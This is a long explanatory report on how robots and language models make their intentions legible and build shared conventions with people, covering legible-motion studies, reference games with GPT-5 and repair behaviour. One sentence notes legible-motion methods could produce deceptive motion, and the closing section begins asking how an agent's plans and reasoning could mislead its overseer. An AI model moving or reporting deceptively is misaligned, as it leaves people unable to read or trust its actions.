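The legibility score averages the probability of the true goal over the whole movement:

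Legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(G* | ξ(S→ξ(t))) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

Dragan and Srinivasa suggest the weight f(t) = T − t, which is largest at the start and falls to zero at the end. If the probability is taken at three moments, with weights of 3, 2 and 1, a reach with probabilities of 0.62, 0.80 and 0.99 scores 0.74, and one with 0.82, 0.90 and 0.99 scores 0.88. Both reaches leave the observer almost certain of the goal by the end, but by then the hand is nearly at the bottle, and the knowledge is of little use to someone who wanted to reach for the other bottle.

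To generate a legible path, the software starts with the most predictable one and repeatedly makes whichever small change would raise the score most. The path bulges away from the other bottle, and more so when the bottles are closer together. Animators have long used such exaggeration to make a character's actions clear, but nobody programmed it into the robot. With three bottles in a row, the most legible path to the middle one is a straight line, because a swing to either side would suggest one of its neighbours. Dragan and Srinivasa add that designers could use the same method to produce ambiguous or deceptive motion.

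### The first experiment and its small effects

According to the model, one path can be more legible and another more predictable for the same task. To test this, the researchers recruited 432 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid jobs, and made videos of a dot on a screen, a two-armed robot called HERB, and a man. Each reached for one of two nearby objects, once directly and once with an exaggerated motion. The researchers kept HERB's timing, elbow position and finger movements the same in both videos, and cropped out the man's head so that his gaze could not reveal the target.

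Some participants, who were told the goal beforehand, imagined and drew the path they expected. They then watched both videos of one character and rated from 1 to 7 how well each matched that path. On average they rated the direct reach 0.8 points higher. The other participants, who did not know the goal, each watched one video and stopped it as soon as they could name the target. They scored more points the earlier they gave a correct answer, and none for a wrong one. Scores averaged 6.75 for the exaggerated reach and 5.73 for the direct one, compared with the 2.5 expected from random guesses at random times.

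Both differences were statistically significant, but in each case the choice of path explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in people's answers. Results also differed by character. People's ratings of the dot fitted the theory. Dragan and Srinivasa say the ratings of the man did too, but the p-value they print for him, 0.28, would not support this and may be a misprint. People found HERB's exaggerated reach at least as predictable as its direct one.

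The researchers also asked five newcomers how they expected HERB to reach for the bottle, and got five different answers. One thought its big hand would knock over the other object if it reached straight ahead. Another expected it to be more careful than a person, and a third expected it to move one joint at a time. The fourth thought it would grasp the bottle from above, and the fifth thought it would push against the other object for support. All five could have been expecting HERB to be efficient, but they disagreed about what was efficient for it. Dragan and Srinivasa attribute the small effects mainly to the difficulty of finding the right cost function for each observer.

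### Why designers limit exaggeration

In the two-bottle example, the formula always rewards a wider swing, because each further step away from the wrong bottle makes that bottle less probable. Dragan and Srinivasa showed in *Generating Legible Motion* that this optimisation can make the path arbitrarily unpredictable. The formula divides probability only among the goals on its list, but a person who sees the arm heading for the far wall may decide that it has broken down or has some other goal.

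To fix this, they set a ceiling, β, on the cost of the path, so that C(ξ) ≤ β. They call the permitted paths a "trust region" because they trust the model of the observer only inside it. To find a suitable ceiling, they made videos of a dot moving towards one of two goals. In one video the dot took the direct path, and in six others it took the most legible path under a ceiling of 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 or 320. They slowed the videos to 28 seconds so that differences in people's reaction times would matter less. Each participant watched one video and stopped it when confident of the goal, which gave 297 usable responses.

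Legibility rose as the ceiling increased to 40, then levelled off. The ceiling explained about a fifth of the variation in scores, a much larger effect than in the first experiment. The researchers had predicted that scores would fall at the highest ceilings, but they found no significant fall. They noticed, however, that with a ceiling of 320, people either guessed at the beginning or waited until the end, as if they had learned little from the middle of the path.

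They therefore showed another 90 people only the first half of a path and asked them to name the goal, rate their confidence, and rate how strongly they believed that the dot was heading for neither goal. Confidence and accuracy were higher at a ceiling of 40 than on the direct path or at 320. People who saw the widest path also believed much more strongly that the dot was heading for neither goal. The evidence that too much exaggeration confuses people comes from this smaller study. The paper prints a p-value of 0.45 for the difference in confidence between 40 and 320, but the test statistic beside it corresponds to a value of about 0.02, so the printed value is probably another misprint.

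The limit keeps the robot away from movements for which the model fails, but Dragan and Srinivasa acknowledge that it does not correct the model. Designers also cannot carry the setting of 40 over to other robots, because it was the best of seven values for a dot, in one scene, with one definition of cost.

### What the observer can see

The original formula assumes that the observer knows the exact position of the robot's hand in three dimensions. But someone sitting beside the robot may hardly notice a swing to the right that is obvious from above. In *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa project the path and the goals onto the flat picture the observer sees and calculate the costs there. From the side, the farther of two bottles appears higher in the picture, so the robot indicates it best by swinging upwards.

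The same paper also covers movement behind an obstacle. An observer learns nothing from the shape of a path they cannot see, so the robot should go straight while hidden and exaggerate its movement only where it is visible. In one test, a dot crossed a hidden area with a small window in it. One version of the path passed through the window, while the other exaggerated to the right and missed it. Among the 94 people whose answers counted, those who saw the path through the window did better. The difference appeared while the other dot was out of sight and nearly disappeared once both dots were visible again.

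A test of the side view, with 196 usable responses, also favoured the adapted path, though by a smaller margin. Near the end, the dot had to come down from its upward swing to reach the goal, and several people thought it was changing its mind about where to go. Observers may also read intent into the correction that an exaggerated movement eventually requires.

With a simulated robot arm, people named the right goal 44 per cent of the time when the movement was adapted to their viewpoint, against 20 per cent when it assumed an observer who could see everything. The two movements had the same duration and trajectory cost. This was a clear improvement, but the paper's pictures show two bottles, and random guessing between two would be right half the time. If those were the only choices, the unadapted movement misled most people, and the adapted one did no better than chance. Nikolaidis and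 colleagues conclude that changing the arm's movement may not be enough from some viewpoints, and suggest adding head and torso movements.

Adapting a motion to one person can also make it less legible to another. For example, the upward swing that helps the person at the side is less legible to an observer with full information. A robot in a busy room will usually have several people around it.

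### Straight reaches, grips and indicators

The formula produces exaggerated movements without using any data on how people show each other what they are reaching for. In *Communicative Cues for Reach-to-Grasp Motions*, Kebüde, Eteke and colleagues (2018) filmed 14 people reaching for one of two bottles standing 5 centimetres apart. Sometimes the experimenter sat opposite and worked on his laptop. At other times he watched, and the participants tried to make their target as clear as possible through movement alone. Their reaches then took 750 milliseconds on average instead of 650, and they opened their hand to its widest earlier in the reach. Many changed their grip, for example by taking the farther bottle from above. Noticeable swings to the side were rare and occurred when one bottle partly blocked the other.

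The team then gave a simulated arm every combination of these four cues, including exaggeration, and showed 30 people 96 short videos. People stopped each video when they were sure of the target. Their score was the share of the video they had watched, or 1 if they guessed wrong, so lower was better. The average was 0.53 without any of the cues and rose to 0.63 with exaggeration alone. It fell to 0.46 with a slower reach and a changed grip, and to 0.44 with all four cues together.

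The experiment may not have tested exaggeration fairly. The arm's swing copied one participant's movements from the first experiment and was not optimised for viewers. They saw it from across the table, on a flat screen that conveyed depth poorly, and Kebüde and colleagues suspect that the viewpoint explains the result. The scoring may also have favoured the slower reach, because reaction time takes up a smaller share of a longer video. The result still shows that a sideways swing is not a universal sign of intent.

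Kebüde and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Dragan and others as evidence that legible motion improves physical collaboration, but they also report findings that favour simpler movements. One study compared three kinds of arm motion, labelled simple, curved and straight. Straight motion conveyed intent better than curved motion, which corresponds to Dragan's legible motion. In 2016, Bodden, Rakita and colleagues found that simple and straight motions could be as expressive as legible ones, depending on how human-like the robot was. A designer who adds a detour therefore needs to check, with that robot and its users, that it helps.

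Workers who share aisles with mobile robots seem to want the simpler kind. In *But Where Are You Going?!*, Fraune and Knepper combined a focus group, an observation and three small studies from Amazon warehouses, where the company is introducing robots that move carts among people. In one study, 16 workers walked around a robot that used light strips as turn signals, and described aloud what they noticed. They talked most about the lights, but the researchers kept asking about them. The robot's motion came next, with twice as many comments as safety and four times as many as any other feature.

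The workers wanted robots to move consistently, with straight paths, few jerks and a steady distance from the walls. To find out where a robot was going, they preferred explicit signals, such as indicators like a car's or a sign on the back with its destination number. In another study, 20 workers and managers acted out encounters in the aisles, some playing the robots. When a "robot" met a person head-on, it flashed a pretend indicator or waved towards the side on which it would pass. Nobody used the early drift to one side that researchers would call legible motion.

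These comments show what workers noticed and asked for, but not which cue would let a worker judge a robot's route soonest. Fraune and Knepper stress that they have not yet tested the suggestions. People may also be unable to ask for a cue they use without knowing it. For example, all participants in Kebüde's first experiment changed the timing of their hand opening when they tried to be clear, but none mentioned it afterwards.

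The workers proposed some movements that would convey meaning. A robot could keep to one side of the aisle to show people where to pass, and it could turn its body to "look both ways" before entering an intersection. Workers also inferred meanings that no designer had intended. One worker saw a robot stop abruptly for no apparent reason and concluded that it could probably stop for a person. A robot that can stop abruptly can't necessarily detect people, and a wrong inference like this could get somebody hurt. On real robots, an emergency stop also overrides the software's planned path, so even a well-designed movement may stop halfway.

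### From movements to decisions and plans

A reach lasts a second or two, but people also need to know which of several longer jobs an agent is doing. They can sometimes tell from the order of its actions. In *Teammates, Am I Clear?*, Faria, Melo and Paiva (2025) give the example of two partners assembling a cabinet with drawers. If one begins by collecting all the pieces of the frame, the other can see that their partner is building the frame and start on the drawers. Fetching each piece only when it is needed would make the partner's goal much less clear.

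Researchers had already applied legibility to the plans of a single agent with a single observer, and Habibian and Losey had used it to divide work among people and robots. Faria and colleagues describe a task as a Markov decision problem. This is a list of the states the world can be in, the actions available, the probability that an action in one state leads to another, and the reward for each action in each state. An ordinary agent looks for the actions that bring in the most reward over time. A legible agent works towards a different reward:

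r_leg(x, a) = P(r_n | x, a)

In this formula, x is the current state, a is the action, and r_n is the reward function for the agent's objective, n. The legible reward, r_leg, is the probability an observer would assign to that objective after seeing the agent take action a in state x. Suppose an agent building the frame would fetch a side panel next with probability 0.5, and an agent building the drawers would do so with probability 0.1. If the observer initially thinks the two jobs are equally likely, the agent building the frame earns a legible reward of 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83, for fetching the panel. It would earn only 0.5 for fetching a box of screws that both agents are equally likely to fetch next.

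The score for the robot arm depends on the whole path so far, whereas this one depends only on the current state and action. A person who has just arrived can therefore read the agent as easily as one who has been there all along. But the calculation leaves out anything a partner who has been there longer has worked out from earlier actions.

The 2025 study tested whether a legible leader helps a team, using only simulated agents. Each team had a leader that knew the order of the objectives and a follower that had to infer the next objective from the leader's actions. The type of follower stayed the same, while the leader either followed the best policy for the task or chose legible actions.

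In the first task, two agents collected six items of food on a grid and had to meet at each item to pick it up. The researchers ran 250 simulations for each kind of leader on grids of seven sizes. Teams with a legible leader finished in significantly fewer steps on five of the seven. On the other two, the averages were almost the same (38 steps against 39, and 54 against 55). The follower also identified the next item sooner with a legible leader, by half a step to one step on grids of up to 8 by 8 squares and by 8 to 17 steps on larger grids. The paper reports that this second improvement was significant on every grid, but its p-value for the smallest grid is 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

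In the second task, two hunters chased seven prey that always moved as far away as they could. On the smallest grid, of 10 by 10 squares, the legible team caught them all in about 90 steps and the ordinary team in about 113. On the two larger grids, both teams took about the same time, and on the largest, a legible leader did not help the follower identify the next prey any sooner. Food stays where it is, so a detour adds only the steps it takes, but Faria and colleagues suggest that prey have more chance to cluster while the leader is making its intention clear. They propose that an agent could act legibly while the prey are spread out and switch to direct pursuit when clusters begin to form.

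These simulations show that the benefit of the extra information can outweigh the drawbacks of providing it if the partner can use it. The follower could use the information because the researchers had given it the possible objectives and a Bayesian method for choosing among them. The simulations provide little evidence about whether a human colleague would draw the same conclusions from the same actions.

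### What the observer must already share

The calculation behind a legible movement assumes a good deal of agreement between the observer and the robot, even though the movement seems to need no agreed code. The observer must have the same list of possible goals as the robot, assign them roughly the same likelihoods, and judge efficiency by the same standard. In the versions tested in these experiments, designers fixed all three before the robot moved.

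A movement meant to help the observer can mislead them if they consider a goal that is missing from the robot's list. Suppose that a third bottle stands to the right of the other two. The cost of reaching it from the start is also 10, and the observer thinks it might be the robot's goal, but the designers left it off the list. After the direct start, the remaining cost to this bottle is 6.5, and the observer gives the true goal a probability of 0.45. After the swing to the right, the remaining cost is only 6. The observer's probability for the true goal drops to 0.35, while that for the third bottle rises to 0.57. The robot still calculates a probability of 0.82 for the true goal because its calculation includes only the first two bottles.

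The prior probabilities can differ for reasons unrelated to the movement. Dragan and Srinivasa note that what people think a robot can do affects which goals they attribute to it. Somebody who believes that an arm is too weak to lift a full bottle is unlikely to consider that bottle a target, however clearly the arm swings towards it. Observers can also differ in their standard of efficiency, as HERB's five observers did. If they cannot agree on what a normal reach looks like, no single departure from it will look like a signal to all of them.

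Legible motion is thus a form of hardcoded common ground, like the blue light on the hospital robot, but it relies on a shared list of possible goals, which is harder to notice than a light. A nurse who doesn't know what blue means at least knows that she doesn't, while an observer with the wrong list of goals can infer a clear goal from the movement and have no reason to doubt it.

Dragan and Srinivasa suggest two ways to close the gap between a robot's standard of efficiency and a person's. The robot could learn the person's standard from movements the person demonstrates, or the person could become familiar with the robot's. In their early results, familiarisation helped when the robot favoured straight, smooth paths, but had severe limitations when it moved less naturally.

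The warehouse workers have had that kind of practice with one another. Fraune and Knepper observed that they seldom use the voice and hand signals from their training when they approach an intersection. They know that an empty pallet jack is usually heading to the centre of the building and a full one to the outbound dock doors, so they can often tell where a colleague is going before the colleague turns. A visitor who saw the same movements without knowing these routes would have to wait for the turn.

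## Can an agent and a person develop shared conventions as they work?

In learned contextual grounding, an agent and a person work out what a signal means from what happens between them as they work, whereas designers choose the goals behind a legible movement before the robot moves. The nurses on Ward 6, for example, learn that the hospital robot pauses beside their desk when it needs a signature. If the robot's software also registers that pausing there brings somebody with a pen, the robot can keep using the pause to ask for one. Unlike a fixed code, this process could cover situations that no designer foresaw, but only if both partners learn the same meaning.

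### How two people arrive at a short name

In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) asked pairs of people to match pictures of baskets by typing to each other. The baskets had no obvious names, and one pair ended up calling one of theirs the "scary rodent". Herbert Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs described how people reach such names in 1986:

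1. One partner offers a description, often a long or tentative one.
2. The other shows how they understood it by choosing a picture, asking a question or suggesting different words.
3. If this reveals a misunderstanding, either partner corrects it.
4. When the same object comes up again, they reuse the words that worked and drop the ones they turned out not to need.

The person looking for the basket supplied part of the name "scary rodent", and the pair had settled on it by the third round. Psychologists call this a conceptual pact, a temporary agreement between particular partners about how to refer to something. Many researchers who study pairs also call it a convention.

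A pact depends on its history. In 1989, Michael Schober and Clark found that people who overheard a matching conversation did worse than the partner who took part, because they could not ask questions. A visitor to Ward 6 who sees the robot pause is in the same position. Pacts are also fairly stable. In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) note that people may keep an established name even when a more efficient one exists.

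A machine needs some equivalent of this history. *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* (2026) describes a matching program that keeps separate records of the names the partners have agreed on, those they are still negotiating and those they have ruled out. The program only interprets a person's descriptions and cannot negotiate by suggesting names of its own.

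### Learning a meaning as Bayesian updating

Bayes' rule, which the robot arm's designers used to model an observer, also describes how a partner learns what a signal means. Suppose a nurse at first thinks two readings of the robot's pause are equally likely. Reading A is that the box contains something to sign for, and reading B is that the robot is waiting for the corridor to clear.

After a pause she opens the box and finds something to sign for. Under reading A she would expect this with probability 0.8, since the robot sometimes stops there for other reasons. Under reading B she would expect it with probability 0.3, because about three boxes in ten contain something to sign for anyway. Her new belief in A is

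P(A | observation) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 0.73

She starts the next pause with this belief. If she again finds something to sign for, the same calculation raises her belief in A from 73 to 88 per cent, and a third time would raise it to 95 per cent. But if the third box contains nothing to sign for, which has a probability of 0.2 under A and 0.7 under B, her belief falls from 88 to 67 per cent.

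The result depends heavily on her first guess. A colleague who gave reading A only a 5 per cent chance would be at 27 per cent after two observations and would need a third to reach even odds. Someone who had never thought of reading A would not reach it by this calculation, however many boxes she opened. Partners can therefore agree quickly if their first guesses are similar, but may need many more exchanges than the work allows if they start far apart.

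The robot must also learn from evidence how the nurse interprets the pause, and her behaviour will change as she learns. Partners must also decide how far a meaning applies with other partners. If the nurse moves to Ward 7, she may expect the robot there to pause for the same reason, but she should be more willing to revise that expectation. *From Partners to Populations* (Hawkins et al., 2023) models this with a hierarchical Bayesian account of how agreements between particular partners become norms for a community.

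### How the repeated reference game works

Researchers study this kind of learning with a game. Two partners see the same set of pictures in different arrangements. One of them, the director, knows which picture is the target and describes it so that the other, the matcher, can find it. The same pictures come up repeatedly. Many versions use tangrams, which are figures made from simple geometric shapes. The same figure might look like a dancer to one person and a bird to another. Since the figures have no accepted names, the partners have to invent them.

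If a convention is forming, the matcher should choose correctly more often, the descriptions should get shorter, and the director should keep using the same words. Researchers look at all three because any one of them alone can be misleading. A director who just said "figure" every time would be brief and consistent, but the matcher would have to guess.

Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, used the game to compare pairs of students, pairs of a student and GPT-5, and pairs of GPT-5 copies. OpenAI's GPT-5 is a language model that can also process pictures. Each pair played 50 rounds, in five blocks that each used all ten tangrams once. The partners swapped roles after each round. The matcher couldn't ask questions, but after each choice both partners saw the target and the matcher's pick. GPT-5 received the same instructions as the students,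 plus directions for formatting its answers. Nobody told the students whether their partner was a person. The researchers analysed data from 109 students.

They measured consistency by counting the distinct words that two successive descriptions of a figure had in common, then dividing by the number of distinct words in the two combined. For example, "the ice skater" and "ice skater leaning left" share two of five distinct words, an overlap of 0.4.

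| Pair | Accuracy, first to last block | Words per description | Overlap with previous block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% to 93% | 20 to 6 | about 0.23 to 0.43 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% to about 70% | about 30 by the end | about 0.23 to 0.30 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% to 99% | 58 to 56 | highest throughout |

### What "failed" means for the mixed pairs

Pairs of a person and an AI improved as they worked together. Their accuracy and overlap rose and their descriptions got shorter, all by statistically significant amounts. They gained about 16 percentage points in accuracy, against 12 for two people, who had less room for improvement. The paper's abstract says that the pairs with an AI "fail", in the sense that human pairs did significantly better on all three measures. After 50 rounds together, a person and GPT-5 still understood each other less often than two people did in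 their first ten. Their accuracy had risen at a steady rate, so a longer game might have narrowed the gap further.

Jones and colleagues looked for causes in the descriptions. People mostly used analogies such as "the ice skater". A smaller model, which the researchers used to sort the descriptions, classed 68 per cent of those between two people as purely analogical, compared with 5 per cent of those between two copies of GPT-5. The copies described angles and triangles, or mixed geometry with analogy. In games between a person and GPT-5, the person often proposed a short name that GPT-5 did not use.

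The researchers also checked whether directors learned from success, which should make them stay closer to their previous wording after getting a figure across than after failing to. This was true of people describing figures to people, people describing them to GPT-5, and GPT-5 describing them to its copy. When GPT-5 described figures to a person, the researchers found no significant difference (p = 0.307). They had not planned this analysis, and a missing difference is weaker evidence than a positive finding. But if there was indeed no difference, GPT-5 repeating "ice skater" would not suggest to the person that the name was now settled, as it would if a human partner repeated it.

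### Shorter messages did not close the gap

A simple explanation would be that GPT-5 wrote too much and in the wrong style. Jones and colleagues tested this in a second experiment with 142 people. They told the model to use analogies, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them further as the game went on. For example, a first description might begin with "leaping dancer" and list several details, but by the fifth block it would be just "leaping dancer".

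The new prompt changed the style as intended. Descriptions in mixed games were now as short as those between two people, and 59 per cent of players thought their partner was human, compared with 12 per cent under the original prompt. Accuracy was slightly higher than under the original prompt (p = 0.04), but the rise in overlap was not significant. Both remained well below the levels of human pairs.

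With these instructions, GPT-5 also kept closer to its earlier wording when that wording had worked for its human partner. This removed the problem the researchers had noticed in the first experiment, but most of the gap remained, so that problem can't have been the main cause. People's attitude to machines probably wasn't the main cause either, since more than half of them believed they were playing with a person.

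Copies of GPT-5 with the same prompt were brief, consistent and highly accurate. The researchers developed the prompt by running games between copies, so it may suit copies better than people. The researchers conclude that partners need a shared way of interpreting the figures before they can build on each other's descriptions. In terms of the nurse's calculation, two copies of a model start with nearly the same first guesses, while a person and a model start with very different ones.

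Some of the difficulty may lie in matching human descriptions to shapes, which a matcher has to do even when there is no convention to learn. Wang and Rambow (2026), in *When Seeing Is Not Enough*, gave eight newer models descriptions that people had written in successful games. Even in its best condition, GPT-5.5 was 40 percentage points less accurate than human matchers on tangrams. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was only 6 points behind, which was not a statistically significant difference. Most models also did better with descriptions written by another AI than by people. The poor results of mixed pairs may therefore depend a good deal on which model is used. A person might do better with Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Wang and Rambow used a simulated director, so their results don't show how a live game would go.

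### Do two copies of a model really form a convention?

The copies may have reached 99 per cent accuracy because their shared training led them to use the same words, rather than because they developed a convention together. To test this, *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compared real pairs with artificial ones. Each artificial pair combined a round from one real pair with a round from another that had described the same target at a similar point in the game. Both speakers in an artificial pair have experience of the figure but have never spoken to each other. If real partners share more wording than artificial ones, their history together must have contributed.

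Among people, the odds that a turn contained wording from the pair's shared vocabulary were almost seven times higher in real pairs than in artificial ones. For GPT-5, an average of 97.9% of turns contained shared wording in real pairs and 98.2% in artificial ones. Its turns were also about eight times as long as people's, so some overlap was almost unavoidable.

People became more efficient too, needing about five turns per target at the start and about two by the middle of the session. GPT-5 needed about two throughout. It succeeded in 95 per cent of rounds, but it failed more often later on, when an established name should have helped most. The comparison has a weakness, because Wang and colleagues ended a session as soon as the model gave away the target's label. GPT-5 pairs referred to each figure less than twice on average, compared with about four times for human pairs, so GPT-5 had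 less opportunity to shorten its references.

This makes the high overlap in the experiment by Jones and colleagues poor evidence of a convention. The rise in accuracy from 56 to 99 per cent is better evidence, because it shows that the copies learned something during the game. But they may have learned it from the feedback after each choice. A third copy that had seen the same feedback might have done just as well as the original partner, but the experiment did not test this.

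### What happened when partners could talk freely

The players in the tangram experiment couldn't ask each other anything, which removed almost all of steps two and three of the human process. But Zeng and colleagues allowed free conversation. In each of four rounds, a director described 12 baskets in order, and the matcher had to find them among 16. The same person or model remained the director throughout. The AI was GPT-5.2 with reasoning turned off, because the researchers wanted quick replies. They analysed 89 pairs.

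Pairs of people began at 80 per cent accuracy and ended above 90, using fewer words and turns each round. No other combination improved significantly. When a person directed and GPT-5.2 matched, accuracy started lowest and stayed flat, though the pairs exchanged far more messages. When GPT-5.2 directed a person, accuracy started at 85 per cent and fell by about 15 points a round. When two copies of GPT-5.2 worked together, accuracy fell from 92 per cent to 77.

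Failure to agree on names explains only part of this fall. In later rounds the AI director sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order, which would lower the score even if the matcher understood every description. But the wording was also unstable. With a human matcher, GPT-5.2 used more and more new words for baskets it had already described. Some matchers asked questions at first but stopped when they seemed to decide there was no point.

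The lack of a reasoning mode may also have mattered. In follow-up games between copies with reasoning turned on, last-round accuracy was 92 to 100 per cent. Zeng and colleagues see no sign of common ground in these games because accuracy did not rise steadily, but that seems a demanding test for pairs that began above 90 per cent. With at most two games per setting, there is little evidence either way. The team also paired GPT-5.2 with models from other companies. With Gemini 3 Pro, accuracy ended at 50 per cent whichever model directed. This fits the idea that copies benefit from interpreting things alike, but the result again comes from only one or two games.

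Copies improved in one of the two experiments and got worse in the other. The first experiment gave feedback after every choice, alternated roles and used a low level of reasoning, and any of these could explain the difference. In both, a person and an untrained model did worse than two people. Work on earlier models gives similar results for AI pairs. According to *TRACE* (2026), Zhao and Conwell found in 2025 that human pairs improved from 78 to 96 per cent over six rounds with a set of tangrams, while pairs of five leading models formed no comparable conventions.

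### Training a model to adapt to its partner

Researchers had been building systems that adapt to a partner for some years before these tests. In *Continual Adaptation for Efficient Machine Communication*, which first appeared in 2019, Hawkins and colleagues treated each new partner as a new domain for the model to learn. Their system adjusted its weights, the numbers that determine its output, during the game. It used the grammar of a description to work out which parts the partners could reuse. With sets of four photographs, it adapted over repeated rounds and allowed increasingly efficient descriptions. However, its partner could not discuss a description with it, and a designer using this method has to keep separate weights for each person.

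*On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Shih et al., 2021) presents a method that represents the rules of a task separately from the conventions an agent shares with a partner. An agent that learns the two together has to relearn both whenever either changes. An agent that separates them can keep the rules when it meets a new partner, and keep the partner's conventions when the two take up a similar task. In the same way, a basketball player who joins a new team already knows how to dribble and only has to learn the team's hand signals. On Ward 7, the hospital robot would still know that certain drugs require a signature, but it would have to learn again how the nurses there interpret a pause.

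Current language models can adapt during a conversation without any change to their weights, because the earlier conversation is part of their input, but they don't usually become more concise. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to become more concise. They had Gemma-3-12B, a fairly small model from Google, describe targets to another model, the listener, over thousands of simulated rounds. Gemma produced four descriptions of each target, and the listener guessed from each one. The training then favoured the shortest description that led to a correct guess over all longer descriptions and all those that failed.

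Suppose the four descriptions have 14, 9, 5 and 3 words, and the listener guesses correctly from all but the three-word one. The five-word description is preferable because it is the shortest that works. Earlier rounds are not part of this rule, but the speaker learns to rely on them because a short description is more likely to work when the listener has seen a longer one before.

The trained model then described pictures to human listeners, in games with four pictures that each came up five times. With photographs, its messages became 41 per cent shorter over the game while success rose by 16 per cent. With tangrams, the figures were 29 and 27 per cent. Listeners also responded faster to this model than to versions not trained for brevity. The listeners had played no part in the training, so the model had learned from simulated partners how to shorten messages in a way that people could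 follow.

The rule had to reward both success and brevity. A model trained only for success made its messages 7 per cent longer over the game. With a model trained only for brevity, a simulated listener did little better than chance. However, the model trained only for success was the most accurate, so a designer might prefer it where a mistake would be serious. Vaduguru and colleagues also warn that a model that aims only to convey its point briefly could leave out information the listener should have.

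Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, took examples of human conversation from 2,000 television scripts, looking for things that characters mention repeatedly. They trained models to prefer the later, shorter mentions once something had come up, but to keep first mentions long, because a model that learned only to be brief would use a short name before its partner could know what it meant. In a word game, the trained models shortened their messages by up to 26 per cent, and the listener, another model, became more accurate.

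These results show that training at least partly explains why ordinary models don't shorten their descriptions. They don't show a person and a model building a convention together. In the experiment by Vaduguru and colleagues, the model always spoke and the person always listened, so the model never had to adopt a name the person had invented, which GPT-5 had trouble doing. The experiment also used four pictures rather than ten, which left fewer ways to make a mistake.

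The human baseline in these studies also makes people look slightly better at forming conventions than they are. In the word game, Hua and colleagues excluded 35.5 per cent of the human speakers from the comparison because those speakers kept changing their wording, apparently after misreading the instructions. Vaduguru and colleagues also found that some people kept producing long, new descriptions, and that their human listeners took longer to respond.

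### Do language models ask, acknowledge and repair?

Outside such games, partners are rarely told after each exchange whether they understood each other, so they have to find out by asking, acknowledging and correcting. Researchers have therefore measured how often language models do these things. Shaikh and colleagues began this work in 2024 by showing that language models presume common ground instead of building it up step by step, according to Wang and colleagues' summary. Zeng and colleagues report that Shaikh and colleagues followed up in 2025 by examining logs of real conversations between people and chatbots. The models started an exchange to check or establish understanding far less often than people did, and early failures to do so predicted worse results later in the conversation.

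Newer models do ask questions when they have to. Wang and Rambow varied how much information a model had about a target before it could ask a simulated director for more. The figures below are percentages of correct choices across pictures of dogs, baskets and tangrams.

| What the matcher received first | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A full description, with no questions allowed | 87.5 | 65.8 |
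| A full description, with questions allowed | 89.9 | 69.5 |
| One uninformative detail, with questions allowed | 89.0 | 71.4 |
| Nothing, with only yes-or-no questions allowed | 56.7 | 59.7 |

All eight models asked more questions when they had less information. These two models almost completely made up for a poor description, which older models might not have managed, but they struggled when they had to work out what to ask. Yes-or-no answers make that task hard for anybody, and the study had no human players under the same rule for comparison.

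An agent needs to recogn
ise its own uncertainty to know when to ask. The models' stated confidence was usually higher than their accuracy justified. They could change an earlier choice when later information suggested a mistake, but did so in under 2 per cent of cases. Of the 49 changes, 26 corrected an error, 18 replaced one wrong answer with another, and 5 turned a right answer into a wrong one.

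A partner can also prompt a repair. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026) gave five models about 5,100 short maths problems, half of which had no answer because information was missing. The models often calculated one anyway, and the best model handled only 45 per cent of the unanswerable problems appropriately. By a rough automatic count, between 42 and 70 per cent of the wrong replies, depending on the model, mentioned the missing information but still gave a number.

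The researchers then questioned every answer, right or wrong. They asked "Are you sure?", asked whether the model was sure of its specific answer, or suggested that the answer should be 36, a number they had picked because it was never correct. GPT-4o kept over 99 per cent of its correct answers to solvable problems, but also more than 70 per cent of its wrong ones. A DeepSeek model corrected 62 to 70 per cent of its wrong answers to solvable problems, but abandoned 31 to 43 per cent of its right ones. Lachenmaier and colleagues conclude that each model is unreliable in its own way. Users therefore learn little from whether a model changes its answer unless they know how that model usually responds to being questioned.

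These tests used scripted questions or a simulated partner. Poelitz and colleagues tested asking questions and repairing misunderstandings with 40 people, each paired with GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. The helper could see a target pattern of four pieces, and the worker had to build it by choosing from 24 similar pieces. The same four pieces came up in each of four puzzles, so the pairs had good reason to name them. In half of the pairs, the helper could also see what the worker had built so far.

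The pairs solved more puzzles when the helper could see the work, but they got no better from one puzzle to the next in either condition. There were significantly fewer questions and corrections when the helper could not see the work. The researchers had expected more, since the partners would then have only words to rely on. In one of these conversations the person, unsure of a move, asked the AI helper "is that right?" It replied that it couldn't see their progress and went straight on to the next piece, leaving the person no way to discover a mistake.

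Something like a convention did form. The software that moved the pieces gave each one a number, and GPT-4.1 mentioned these numbers when it was the worker. Some people adopted them, writing "ID0" where they might have written "the spiral", but GPT-4.1 kept adding its long descriptions to the numbers. People had to remember which number belonged to which piece or ask for a list.

In another pair, the person told GPT-4.1 to place a cream piece with horizontal lines, then had to tell it to rotate the piece by 90 degrees. When the same piece came up in the next puzzle, GPT-4.1 again placed it without rotating it, and the person typed the same correction again. Two people would probably have treated the first correction as settling how that piece should go, but GPT-4.1 had applied it only to that move.

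## Do a language-model agent's plans and reasoning show what it is trying to do?

The language models in the matching games only had to describe pictures or pick them out. Developers also use such models to build agents that can open files, run commands, search the web and send messages. An agent may work for an hour without anyone watching each step, so people judge it largely by what it writes about its work.

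Suppose the hospital's delivery robot has started announcing every delivery twice, and a programmer asks a coding agent to fix the fault. The agent writes a short plan, reads the code, asks whether it may restart the message service, sends a progress report, changes some files and ends with a summary. Its software logs every action. In some products the programmer can also read the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning text the model writes before it answers or acts.

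| What the programmer sees | What she can learn from it | How it can mislead her |
|---|---|---|
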